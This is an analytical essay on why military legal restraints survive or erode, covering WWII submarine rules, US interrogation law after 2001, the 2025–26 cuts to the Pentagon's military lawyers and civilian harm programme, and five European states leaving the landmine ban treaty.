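Training may work only when it fits how an armed service already believes it should fight. Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, tested this idea in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), using the Second World War. He rated the strength of international rules by how specific, durable and widely accepted they were. He found that restraint was better predicted by each service's organisational culture, meaning its settled idea of how to fight, which he inferred from prewar doctrine, plans and exercises.

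Germany and Britain had both accepted a 1936 protocol that set an unusually clear rule for submarines. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the crew and passengers somewhere safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The German navy, whose submariners had practised attacks on convoys, abandoned the rule in stages within months of the outbreak of war. The Royal Navy kept to it until April 1940, although German ships carrying Swedish iron ore were tempting targets. British admirals saw submarines as support for the battle fleet and had made few plans to use them against trade.

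Britain had another reason for restraint, since it depended on imports and gained more than anyone from a rule protecting merchant ships. Legro can reply that this reason weakened once Germany had broken the rule, yet British restraint lasted for months longer. The American case is harder for him to explain. The US Navy had also trained its submariners mainly to attack warships, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Crews took much longer to change how they fought, and the navy replaced many captains who proved too cautious.

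### Torture after 2001

The United States had almost every safeguard against torture when it began taking prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had ratified the Geneva Conventions and the UN Convention against Torture, and Congress had made torture abroad a federal crime in 1994. The armed forces had taught humane treatment of prisoners for decades.

In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda prisoners. That August the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons. By a Senate committee's count, it subjected at least 39 of them to methods such as waterboarding, being slammed against walls and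 being kept awake for days.

In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved hooding, stress positions and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Navy investigators had told the Navy's civilian general counsel, Alberto Mora, about abuse there. In January he warned that he would put his objections in a signed memo, and Rumsfeld withdrew the approval the same day. A working group then drew up new rules, and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all objected in writing to its legal reasoning. The Air Force's Jack Rives warned that some of the proposed techniques were crimes under American law. The Justice Department's reading of the law prevailed, but the list that Rumsfeld approved in April 2003 was milder than the December one.

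The lawyers had won a partial victory inside one department, but they had no say over the CIA and couldn't stop harsh methods from spreading to Iraq and Afghanistan. At Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad, guards photographed themselves abusing naked prisoners. Joseph Darby, a soldier in the same unit, gave the pictures to Army investigators in January 2004. Courts-martial convicted eleven enlisted soldiers, but no court tried the officials who had written or approved the legal opinions.

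Some officers still objected because of their training. Ian Fishback, an Army captain and West Point graduate, spent 17 months asking his superiors which rules applied to prisoners and got no clear answer. In September 2005 he wrote to Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnam had tortured as a prisoner of war. *Mixed Messages* (Joyce 2021), a study of the foreign armies that the United States trains, describes a similar problem. Soldiers learn to respect human rights and also to obey civilian leaders, and these lessons conflict when the leaders want abuse.

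### A statute that refers to a manual

McCain turned the complaint into law. The Senate backed his amendment 90 to 9, and the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by any American agency. It also limited interrogators in Defense Department facilities to the methods listed in the Army's field manual on interrogation. In 2006 the Army published a new edition that expressly forbids waterboarding, hooding and the use of dogs.

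The CIA could still use methods outside the manual. Congress passed a bill in 2008 to bind the agency too, but President Bush vetoed it. President Obama imposed the limit by executive order in January 2009. Because a successor could have revoked the order just as quickly, Congress wrote the limit into the annual defence act in 2015, after the Senate approved it by 78 votes to 21. The act covers every agency that holds prisoners in an armed conflict, except the FBI and other law enforcement bodies, and requires the government to give the Red Cross prompt access to the prisoners.

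Congress defined the permitted methods by referring to the Army's field manual, or a similar successor, instead of listing them in the act. The Army writes the manual, and the defense secretary can have it revised without a vote in Congress, much as he can revise the department's directive on autonomous weapons. Some national laws on chemical weapons similarly refer to the treaty's list of chemicals, but all the treaty's members control that list, while the executive branch can rewrite the list that limits its own interrogators.

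Congress guarded against this danger by requiring the Pentagon to review the manual every three years, publish changes 30 days before they take effect, and make sure that the methods don't involve "the use or threat of force". A secret return to waterboarding would therefore be illegal, and the older bans on torture and cruel treatment apply whatever the manual contains. The protections against isolation and sleep deprivation are weaker, because these methods don't require force. An appendix to the 2006 manual already lets interrogators separate some prisoners from others for 30 days, with as little as four hours of sleep a night, and a later edition could extend this. A stricter law might have let the Army remove methods on its own but required Congress to approve any additions.

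Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". In January 2017 newspapers published a draft executive order that would have reopened the question of secret CIA prisons and ordered a review of the manual. McCain replied that the president could sign whatever he liked, but the law was the law. Trump never signed the draft. His defense secretary, the retired Marine general James Mattis, had told him that cigarettes and beer worked better than torture in getting prisoners to talk. Trump said he still thought torture worked but would defer to Mattis.

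This is a better test than most, because a president openly disagreed with the commitment and it survived. It isn't clear how much the statute contributed. Trump deferred to a general's professional opinion before anyone had to enforce the law against him, and by then the United States was capturing few prisoners.

### The dismissals of February 2025

The interrogation dispute also led Congress to protect the military's lawyers. Since 2004 a statute has forbidden Defense Department officials to interfere with the ability of the services' top lawyers to give independent legal advice, though it does not guarantee those lawyers their posts.

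In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, explaining that they were "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief" (Defense One, *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system*, 2026).

Hegseth then took many lawyers away from their military work. In the administration's first year, he authorised the loan of more than 600 judge advocates to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, and dozens more later worked as federal prosecutors. In June 2026, Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited such loans (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). Less than two weeks later, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026) reported that a provision with bipartisan support would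 direct congressional auditors to examine the loans' effect on readiness and morale.

Hegseth complained about military lawyers doing civilian work. In March 2026 he ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the legal offices, as quoted in Olay's *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (2026). The written order, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), is milder than the video in which he announced it. It assigns contracts, real estate and most civilian matters to the civilian general counsels, who are political appointees, but leaves military justice and the law of armed conflict with the judge advocates. It requires any reform to preserve the judge advocates' statutory independence and allows the services' top lawyers to be promoted to three-star rank. If the services follow the order, judge advocates could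 have more time for the laws of war. The services had 45 days to report, and Just Security's *Armed Forces Need Military Justice Review Panel* noted after the deadline that no results were public.

Outside oversight has weakened. In 2025 Hegseth disbanded a panel of 13 independent experts that Congress had created to review military justice and report back to Congress, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). In May 2026 he set up another panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, who is part of the system it examines. In November the Pentagon still described a review of the legal system as "forthcoming", judging by the headline of Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026).

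Senior people have kept leaving. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced in July 2026 that he would retire nearly a year early. He explained that he had lived apart from his wife for two years (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*), and there is no public evidence that he was pushed out.

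The new Air Force chief lawyer, Christopher Eason, came from the Oklahoma National Guard. He rescinded all his predecessors' opinions, which go back 55 years, effective 1 September 2026. According to *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026), the Air Force explained that many of the opinions were out of date and that lawyers may still use them as "persuasive analytical authority", but an internal message instructed lawyers not to "cite, rely upon, or apply" them as precedent. Savage's sources said that the opinions dealt with matters such as promotions, discharges and religious accommodation, and had never been binding, so the effect on the laws of war is probably small. Still, the case shows that one officer can withdraw, without a vote, the kind of past decisions that Koh and the Chayeses expect to guide later officials.

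A more serious claim is that commanders and civilian leaders no longer ask military lawyers for advice. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One that serving judge advocates had no say in the legal opinions behind the war with Iran and the strikes on suspected drug boats that began in September 2025. He said civilian lawyers write the opinions and military lawyers carry them out. Lepper belongs to a group of former judge advocates who oppose the administration's conduct, and he was passing on what others had told him. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, had warned before the first strike that the killings could be unlawful, and that more senior officials overruled him. If this is right, at least one military lawyer still gave independent advice after the dismissals, but it didn't stop the strikes.

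During the first attack, on 2 September 2025, American forces fired again on the wrecked boat and killed two survivors. The administration maintains that this second strike was lawful. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

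## The Pentagon's civilian protection office

Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an attack is lawful. In the early 2020s the Pentagon also built a programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, to help commanders work out which civilians were likely to be near a target and to learn from strikes that killed the wrong people. In an unusually well-documented case of hollowing out, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed most of the programme's staff and money while the laws behind it stayed in force.

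The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions to protect civilians, but no treaty requires a government to keep an office for this. The American programme rests on two US statutes, a 2016 executive order and the Pentagon's own policies, which help the armed forces meet their duties under the laws of war. Closing the programme would not in itself break the Geneva Conventions.

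### Building the programme

In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to name a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The requirement is a note to section 134 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. Among other things, the policy must give the public a way to report civilian deaths and make sure commands share what they learn from past mistakes. The Pentagon named the official that October. But it did not issue the policy until December 2023, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

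The work became more urgent after August 2021, when an American missile strike in Kabul during the withdrawal from Afghanistan killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. According to ProPublica, that strike and a New York Times investigation of earlier strikes led the Pentagon to adopt an action plan in August 2022. The plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions that the armed forces were supposed to finish by the end of September 2025.

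One objective was to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a small office near the Pentagon for training, research and data. Congress wrote the centre into law that December. Under section 184 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defence secretary "shall operate" the centre. The section lists nine uses for the centre, including keeping a repository of information on civilian harm, and requires a public report every year, but it sets no minimum staff or budget.

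Many of the programme's other staff worked at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. Some mapped the homes, hospitals and power lines around possible targets. "Red teams" looked for signs that planners had misidentified a building, and assessment cells examined reports that strikes had killed civilians. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*. Its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns for such programmes.

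The programme had problems before anyone tried to close it. Its steering committee of senior officials did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, with less than a year of the plan left. Users who tested a new shared database found it unusable. In February 2025, the inspector general nevertheless rated most of the 11 objectives "mostly complete" (seven in the report's main text, six in an appendix), but that rating required only slightly more than half of an objective's actions to be complete or mostly complete.

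### Cuts without an announced decision

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army each sent Hegseth proposals to abolish or shrink the centre, which the Army housed. The Army also wanted to drop the action plan and the civilian harm policy.

Hegseth could cancel the action plan himself because it was only a department document. The policy was better protected because section 134 requires the Pentagon to have one, but he could presumably have rewritten it. The Just Security article concludes that only Congress could abolish the centre. The Pentagon apparently agreed, because on 29 May 2025 it asked Congress to repeal section 184, but Congress left the section in place.

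The programme was already shrinking by then. The inspector general found that Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026, but many offices had not waited for one. An official at one command said the command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped all its work on civilian harm, including the database and the red-team instructors. The steering committee did not meet after December 2024.

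Officials stopped following the policy because they expected it to change, which counts against Chayes and Chayes's argument that officials keep following an agreed policy until someone persuades the government to change it. The programme may have been too new for officials to have formed habits around it. Its central policy was 14 months old in February 2025, and only five of the ten commands the inspector general examined had drafted their own versions.

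### The commanders' poll

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that in early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders for their views on three options: cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or eliminating the programme.

The poll did not include an option to leave the programme alone. Nine of the eleven commanders chose the first option, the mildest cut, which would have removed about two-thirds of the staff. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. The article describes this as every commander rebuffing Hegseth, which is fair to the extent that none supported abolition or a deeper cut.

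Some of those nine clearly wanted more than they had chosen. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, pressed to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it ended up with one. It had argued in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and make American strikes less efficient. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, disagreed with the Army's view that the programme was redundant.

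The office probably had about as much military support as it could have hoped for, and the officers defended it on grounds of lethality, Hegseth's own priority. They still lost, because commanders can only advise the secretary, who controls posts and budgets. By contrast, James Mattis, whose advice on torture Trump had accepted, was himself the defence secretary.

As with the civilian protection office, Hegseth decided to do only what the law required for the Women, Peace and Security programme, which tries to increase the role of women in security work. He announced this in April 2025 and said the Pentagon would fight to end the programme in the next budget. Trump himself had signed the law in 2017. *Secretary Hegseth Ends WPS Program Despite Joint Staff Support* (McBrien, 2025) describes a Joint Staff memo showing that nearly every command recommended keeping the programme, which cost less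 than $5 million a year.

### How much was left

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Centre's staff | About 40 (January 2025) | 9 (September 2025) |
| Central Command's specialists | 16, or about 10 by another count | 1 |
| Staff of the whole programme | Between 150 and 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Money | $72.8 million estimated as needed | $11.6 million appropriated for 2026 |

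The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) counts seven civilians and two service members at the centre on 30 September 2025. The Just Security article, published in mid-2026, gives seven, probably because it leaves out the two service members. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), in The Intercept, cites two defence officials who said in July that the centre still had nine staff. The department says the centre lost about two-thirds of its staff, but a fall from 40 to nine is a loss of more than three-quarters.

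Congress provided the $11.6 million although the Pentagon had asked to cut the funding. The sum was about 16 percent of what the Pentagon had once estimated the action plan would need, but more than the $7 million a year that the centre used to cost. It was therefore enough to run the centre, which Congress had written into law, but not the teams at the commands as well. According to the Just Security article, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has spent any of the money on civilian protection. For 2027 the Pentagon appears to have requested nothing for the programme, out of a total request of $1.5 trillion, so saving money was probably not the main reason for the cuts.

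The losses soon affected work described in the statutes. After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, the British monitoring group Airwars tried to report civilian casualties to Southern Command, which had no way to receive the reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the centre, which by then had nine people.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, put far more pressure on the system. On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to early accounts of the military's investigation, the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, the kind of error the red teams were meant to catch. But current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a full team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

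The effect on investigations is clearer. Central Command had one specialist for a campaign that used 13,629 munitions. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that the military could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend checking, and that only the Minab strike matched an American attack. Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents involving civilian casualties in Iran, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Israel was also bombing the country, so some of these may have been Israeli strikes.

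### Is a staffed office enough?

The inspector general reported on 13 May 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline. He concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which section 134 requires it to have and follow. The loss of the database mattered especially because the Pentagon had designed it to help the centre carry out three of its nine statutory purposes. The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon write a plan for complying with both statutes, covering the people and tools it would need.

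Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had already replied to a draft in December 2025. He argued that the department was complying with section 134 because it had named the senior official, and with section 184 because the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan, but said reviews would bring the centre and the policy into line with "current leadership's priorities and direction".

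The inspector general disagreed on both points, because section 134 also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy and section 184 gives the centre specific tasks. The text of section 184 supports this reading. One sentence requires the secretary to operate the centre, and another provides that it "shall be used to" carry out the listed work. Colby's answer addresses only the requirement to operate it. His position is stronger on the amount of work required, because the statute does not specify how much training or research is enough.

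The department can also point to the centre's work. According to its annual report, the centre made progress on every statutory purpose in the year to September 2025, although work on the database had stalled. The centre trained 212 people, wrote ten guidance notes and ran a week-long course on assessing civilian harm. It also developed an AI assistant that, in one Army exercise, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent. The Pentagon also still publishes figures on civilian deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports its count for 2025, which excludes the strikes on suspected drug boats.

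Some of the centre's achievements date from before the cuts, and people who know the office doubt that its work now has much influence on operations. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, told The Intercept that the Pentagon kept a remnant of it so that it could say it was following the law. Bryant has reason to be angry, since he says the Pentagon forced him out after he exposed the cuts, but a serving official agreed with him. Officials also said the centre had no part in investigating major incidents such as the Minab strike.

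Nobody had an easy way to settle the legal argument. The inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them, and officials had refused his staff access to the tool that tracked the plan's progress. Both of the report's recommendations remained unresolved when it came out. Private groups could sue the Dutch government over F-35 parts, but American courts usually require plaintiffs to show that they suffered a specific injury, which would be difficult for a group complaining about an understaffed office.

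Congress had several months of warning before the inspector general reported. It had refused to repeal the law and had provided some money, but it had not forced the Pentagon to rehire anyone. At a House hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the armed services committee, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Smith's statement went further than the inspector general's report, which had said only that the department might not be complying with its policy. According to Army Times, Driscoll replied that the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm and that some of the disruption came from restructuring. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth a letter with 20 questions, and a spokesperson said the department would answer them directly. Democrats were in the minority in both houses, so they could not pass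 a spending bill or issue a committee subpoena without Republican votes.

### A proposal to rebuild

By then Colby had changed his position. In April 2026 he sent Hegseth a proposal to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size. This was roughly the smallest cut Hegseth had offered the commanders a year earlier. Regional commands would rebuild their teams, and the centre would move from the Army, which had wanted to close it, to the Joint Staff, which had defended it. There the centre could also work more easily with the Navy and Air Force, which were carrying out most of the strikes.

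The commanders endorsed the plan, and one defence official told ProPublica that the programme would be "dead" without them. Their support may therefore have mattered more in 2026 than in 2025. But the school strike and pressure from Congress came in between, and the public evidence does not show which of these persuaded Colby.

On 31 August 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman) reported that Hegseth had not yet approved the proposal, and there is no public sign that he has since. In September, Western governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States, which had helped found the group, sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

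Section 184 has so far preserved a nine-person centre. The Pentagon could cite the centre when the inspector general asked about compliance, which may have made the cuts easier to defend. The centre also kept some experienced staff, who in 2025 collected the programme's guidance and training materials in a library on a classified network. If Hegseth or a successor approves the 70 posts, the new staff can start from that library, and Congress will not have to pass another law to create the centre.

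## The mine ban and the five European withdrawals

The Pentagon left the law on its civilian protection centre in place but removed most of the centre's work. Five European democracies acted more openly when they left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Their governments announced in 2025 that they wanted to leave, their parliaments agreed by large majorities, and they gave the required six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty.

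An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. The Ottawa Convention, which governments signed in December 1997, bans only mines of this kind, so armies may keep anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier fires by hand.

### What members had to change at home

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they cannot join with reservations (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Article 9 requires each member to take legal and administrative measures, including criminal penalties, against anyone who breaks the ban within territory it controls. Members also report to the United Nations every year. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, and unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it doesn't require members to set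 up a national authority.

Many members have never passed the laws. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of the ICBL-CMC campaign against landmines, counts more than 50 of the then 166 members without adequate legislation. In March 2025, a committee of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention wrote to 43 members with outstanding commitments under Article 9. The campaign wants a separate mine statute in every country, which may explain its higher figure. By either count, between a quarter and a third of members lack proper laws, a share similar to that for chemical weapons.

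Members did better at destroying their stockpiles. By late 2025, 94 members had finished, and together they had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Only Greece and Ukraine still held stocks past their deadlines, which were in 2008 and 2010 respectively.

Finland had to change more than most. According to BASIC, a British think tank, it joined despite an overwhelming belief that its defence doctrine depended on mines. The government sent parliament the bill in August 2011, Finland became a member in 2012, and breaking the ban became a crime under Finnish law. The army destroyed the last of about a million mines in August 2015 and bought other equipment to replace them. Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* lists modern anti-tank mines, directional charges, night-vision devices, drones, reconnaissance equipment and rocket launchers. Finland's commitment was harder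 than the easy promises Downs and colleagues describe, because the country gave up a weapon its soldiers valued while a neighbour kept its own.

### Nine months from proposal to exit

On 7 October 2024, Finland and the other Nordic countries told the United Nations that they remained committed to the mine ban and urged every state to join. The next month, Finland's military commander publicly reopened the question. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo told a Nordic-Baltic summit that Finland was having a serious discussion about mines, and Estonia's prime minister said Estonia was "following the Finnish lead", as SpaceWar reported.

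On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. They wrote that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that Latvia's government started the process the same day. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced on 1 April that his country would prepare to leave as well.

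| Country | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Notice given | Exit | Time from proposal to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 to 14, April | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 9 months |
| Lithuania | 107 to 0, May | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 9 months |
| Estonia | 81 to 1, June | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 9 months |
| Finland | 157 to 18, June | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 9 months |
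| Poland | 413 to 15, June (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 11 months |

The treaty's notice period accounts for more than half of the delay before withdrawal in every case. The three Baltic states and Finland took only about 100 days to go from a public proposal to a formal notice. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the parliamentary procedures "formal, but rushed". Still, each country held a parliamentary vote, whereas an American president can in practice withdraw from a treaty without Congress.

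Exempting India from the nuclear export rules took much longer than these withdrawals, partly because other governments had to agree. A member of the Ottawa Convention can leave without anyone's consent, so the other members could only object. At least 22 of them did, along with the UN Secretary-General and 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members recorded their "regret". *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that New Zealand, also speaking for four Latin American countries, complained that the text was too weak.

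### Finland may lay mines but has few to lay

Since 10 January 2026 Finland has been legally free to make and use anti-personnel mines, but this did not in itself give it the means to lay them in useful numbers. The army had destroyed its stock, except for more than 12,000 mines kept for training and research, as the treaty allows. Finland had no production line, and conscripts had trained without the weapon for more than a decade, though older reservists presumably still remembered how to use it.

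The Finnish Defence Forces set out a plan on the day of the exit. Instructors would start training in early 2026, and conscripts would follow. Talks with Finnish manufacturers would begin at about the same time, and the first new mines would arrive during 2027. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the inspector of engineers, wanted a simple, cheap design that factories could produce quickly in an emergency. More advanced mines, with better sensors or the ability to disarm themselves, would come later.

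In the meantime, the army planned to adapt its existing directional fragmentation charges, which throw metal fragments in one direction. The treaty permits these charges as long as a soldier sets them off, but adding a tripwire turns them into banned mines. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) summarises a November study by FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which expects Finland to convert its charges first. FOI thinks training will probably start in late 2026, once Finland has converted enough of them, so the timetable seems to have slipped by several months. It expects the full capability by the end of 2027.

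Finland plans to buy a million mines for about 100 million euros, or roughly 100 euros each, and complete the stock by 2028, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. The size of the order, which became public in October 2026, is about the same as the number of mines Finland had destroyed by 2015.

The legal reversal took nine months from Orpo's announcement. The first new mines will have taken at least 21 months, and the full stock around three years or more. Destroying the old mines therefore delayed rearmament beyond the end of the legal ban, and during that delay a new government could have cancelled the order cheaply. The delay was only a year or two, because a mine is a simple device and a wealthy country can start making it again without much difficulty. The converted charges shorten the delay further,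 because Finland could use a length of wire to turn some of the equipment it had acquired to live without mines into mines.

Poland also destroyed more than a million mines, finishing in 2016. Poland and Lithuania have announced plans for production as well.

### Why the ban gave way

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the obvious cause of the withdrawals, but it doesn't explain their timing, since the five countries stayed in the treaty for three more years. FOI's *Från umbärlig til nödvändig* attributes Finland's change of mind above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the fighting in Ukraine. Russian infantry there often attacks on foot in small groups, and anti-personnel mines are more useful against these than against armoured columns. FOI also cites political changes in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy.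 In early 2025 the American government suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies, which gave countries near Russia a reason to want cheap weapons of their own.

Another explanation, that the armed forces had never stopped believing in mines, fits Finland when it joined the treaty but fits the later record less well. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces wrote that they did not see anti-personnel mines as "a critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 Latvia's forces assessed the treaty and advised against leaving. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued that mines do little against mechanised troops and that guarding minefields around the clock in peacetime would take too many people. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw, but three months later his minister recommended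 withdrawal.

These statements should be read somewhat cautiously, because officers who have to work within a ban have a reason to assure the public that they can. Merilo's word "currently" also left him room to change his mind. Still, at least in Latvia and Estonia, politicians seem to have moved toward withdrawal before their soldiers did.

Unlike the chemical weapons ban, the mine ban also had few officials or companies with their own reasons to defend it. Once Finland and Poland had destroyed their mines, the treaty required little of them beyond a yearly report. The weapons that replaced the mines didn't create a strong interest in keeping the ban either, because the Finnish army treats mines as "one addition" to its drones and rocket launchers, and no unit had to give anything up for them.

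Changes in training had left soldiers without the skill of laying mines, but officers may still have thought about defending the country in the same way. Finnish doctrine still relied on slowing an invader in forests and along roads, and mines suit that plan well. Legro's study of submarine warfare suggests that a rule is fragile when it conflicts with how a military service wants to fight.

### Norway and Sweden stay in

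Norway also borders Russia, and it has stayed in the treaty. In April 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision to leave. He argued that if committed states weakened the ban, the stigma on mines would fade and warring parties elsewhere would find it easier to use them. Norway joined the formal objections that June, and that year it also chaired a group studying a fund to help members clear their minefields.

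Norway has stayed in the mine ban, which shows that a border with Russia doesn't by itself make a democracy leave. But Norway's border is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's runs for more than 1,300 kilometres, much of it through forest, and the Finnish army relies on large numbers of reservists to defend it. Norway would probably gain less than Finland from leaving.

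Norway would also lose more by withdrawing. Diplomats adopted the treaty's text in Oslo in September 1997, and Norway has funded mine clearance around the world ever since. Norwegian People's Aid, one of the largest clearance organisations, is based there. Norway therefore has a reputation to protect, and people whose work is tied to the treaty would fight a withdrawal. With only one such case, we can't tell how much of Norway's choice to stay comes from geography and how much from these commitments.

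Sweden has no land border with Russia, but it leads the NATO land force in Finland, and its mine ban now restricts its soldiers there. FOI concludes that under Sweden's current reading of the treaty, its forces may not transport anti-personnel mines, help plan operations that use them, or operate in sectors where Finns have laid them. Swedish personnel who did so could face prosecution.

This domestic anchor is working as its designers intended, but at an inconvenient time, and it has created pressure to loosen the rule. FOI advises the allies to find a solution quickly, and Sweden could interpret the treaty less strictly without leaving it. Norwegian troops would presumably face similar difficulties working alongside Finnish troops.

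### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

A member that gives notice of withdrawal must wait six months to leave, and if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Governments wrote this into Article 20 because a ban on a weapon of war would do little good if a member could leave it when attacked.

Ukraine, a member since the mid-2000s, therefore could not leave the treaty as its neighbours did. President Zelensky announced on 29 June 2025 that he had signed a decree proposing withdrawal, but a withdrawal notice would not have taken effect while the war continued. In July Ukraine's parliament instead passed a law suspending the treaty until the end of the war, and the government notified the United Nations of the suspension on 18 July.

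Ukraine relied on a general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that sometimes allows a country to suspend a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally. It argued that it had accepted the mine ban on the assumption that Russia, Britain and the United States would keep their promise in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion had destroyed that assumption.

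ICBL-CMC answers that the Vienna Convention's rule does not apply in armed conflict, and cites its Article 73. That article is weaker support than the campaign suggests, since it only leaves open how war affects a treaty. A better reply is that the Ottawa Convention expressly covers wartime, allows no reservations and forbids members at war to leave, so war can hardly count as an unforeseen circumstance. The other members took this view in December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend, when they affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* warned that accepting a suspension would have given every member a way out in wartime, when civilians most need protection.

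The clause has kept Ukraine in the treaty but has not stopped it from using mines. Human Rights Watch says Ukraine has used them since 2022, and ICBL-CMC found growing signs of use in 2024 and 2025, though it could not establish the scale. Ukraine is still legally bound to destroy its stock and clear its land, which may matter once the fighting ends.

The bar on leaving in wartime also gives governments that fear a war a reason to leave early. A Finnish government that thought it might one day need mines had to act before a war started, and it could see what had happened to Ukraine. Finland therefore had a reason to leave even though Orpo said, when he announced the decision, that it was "not currently facing an immediate military threat". The clause was meant to keep members in the treaty during a war, but it probably helped persuade the five countries to withdraw.

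### The governments' case and the critics' case

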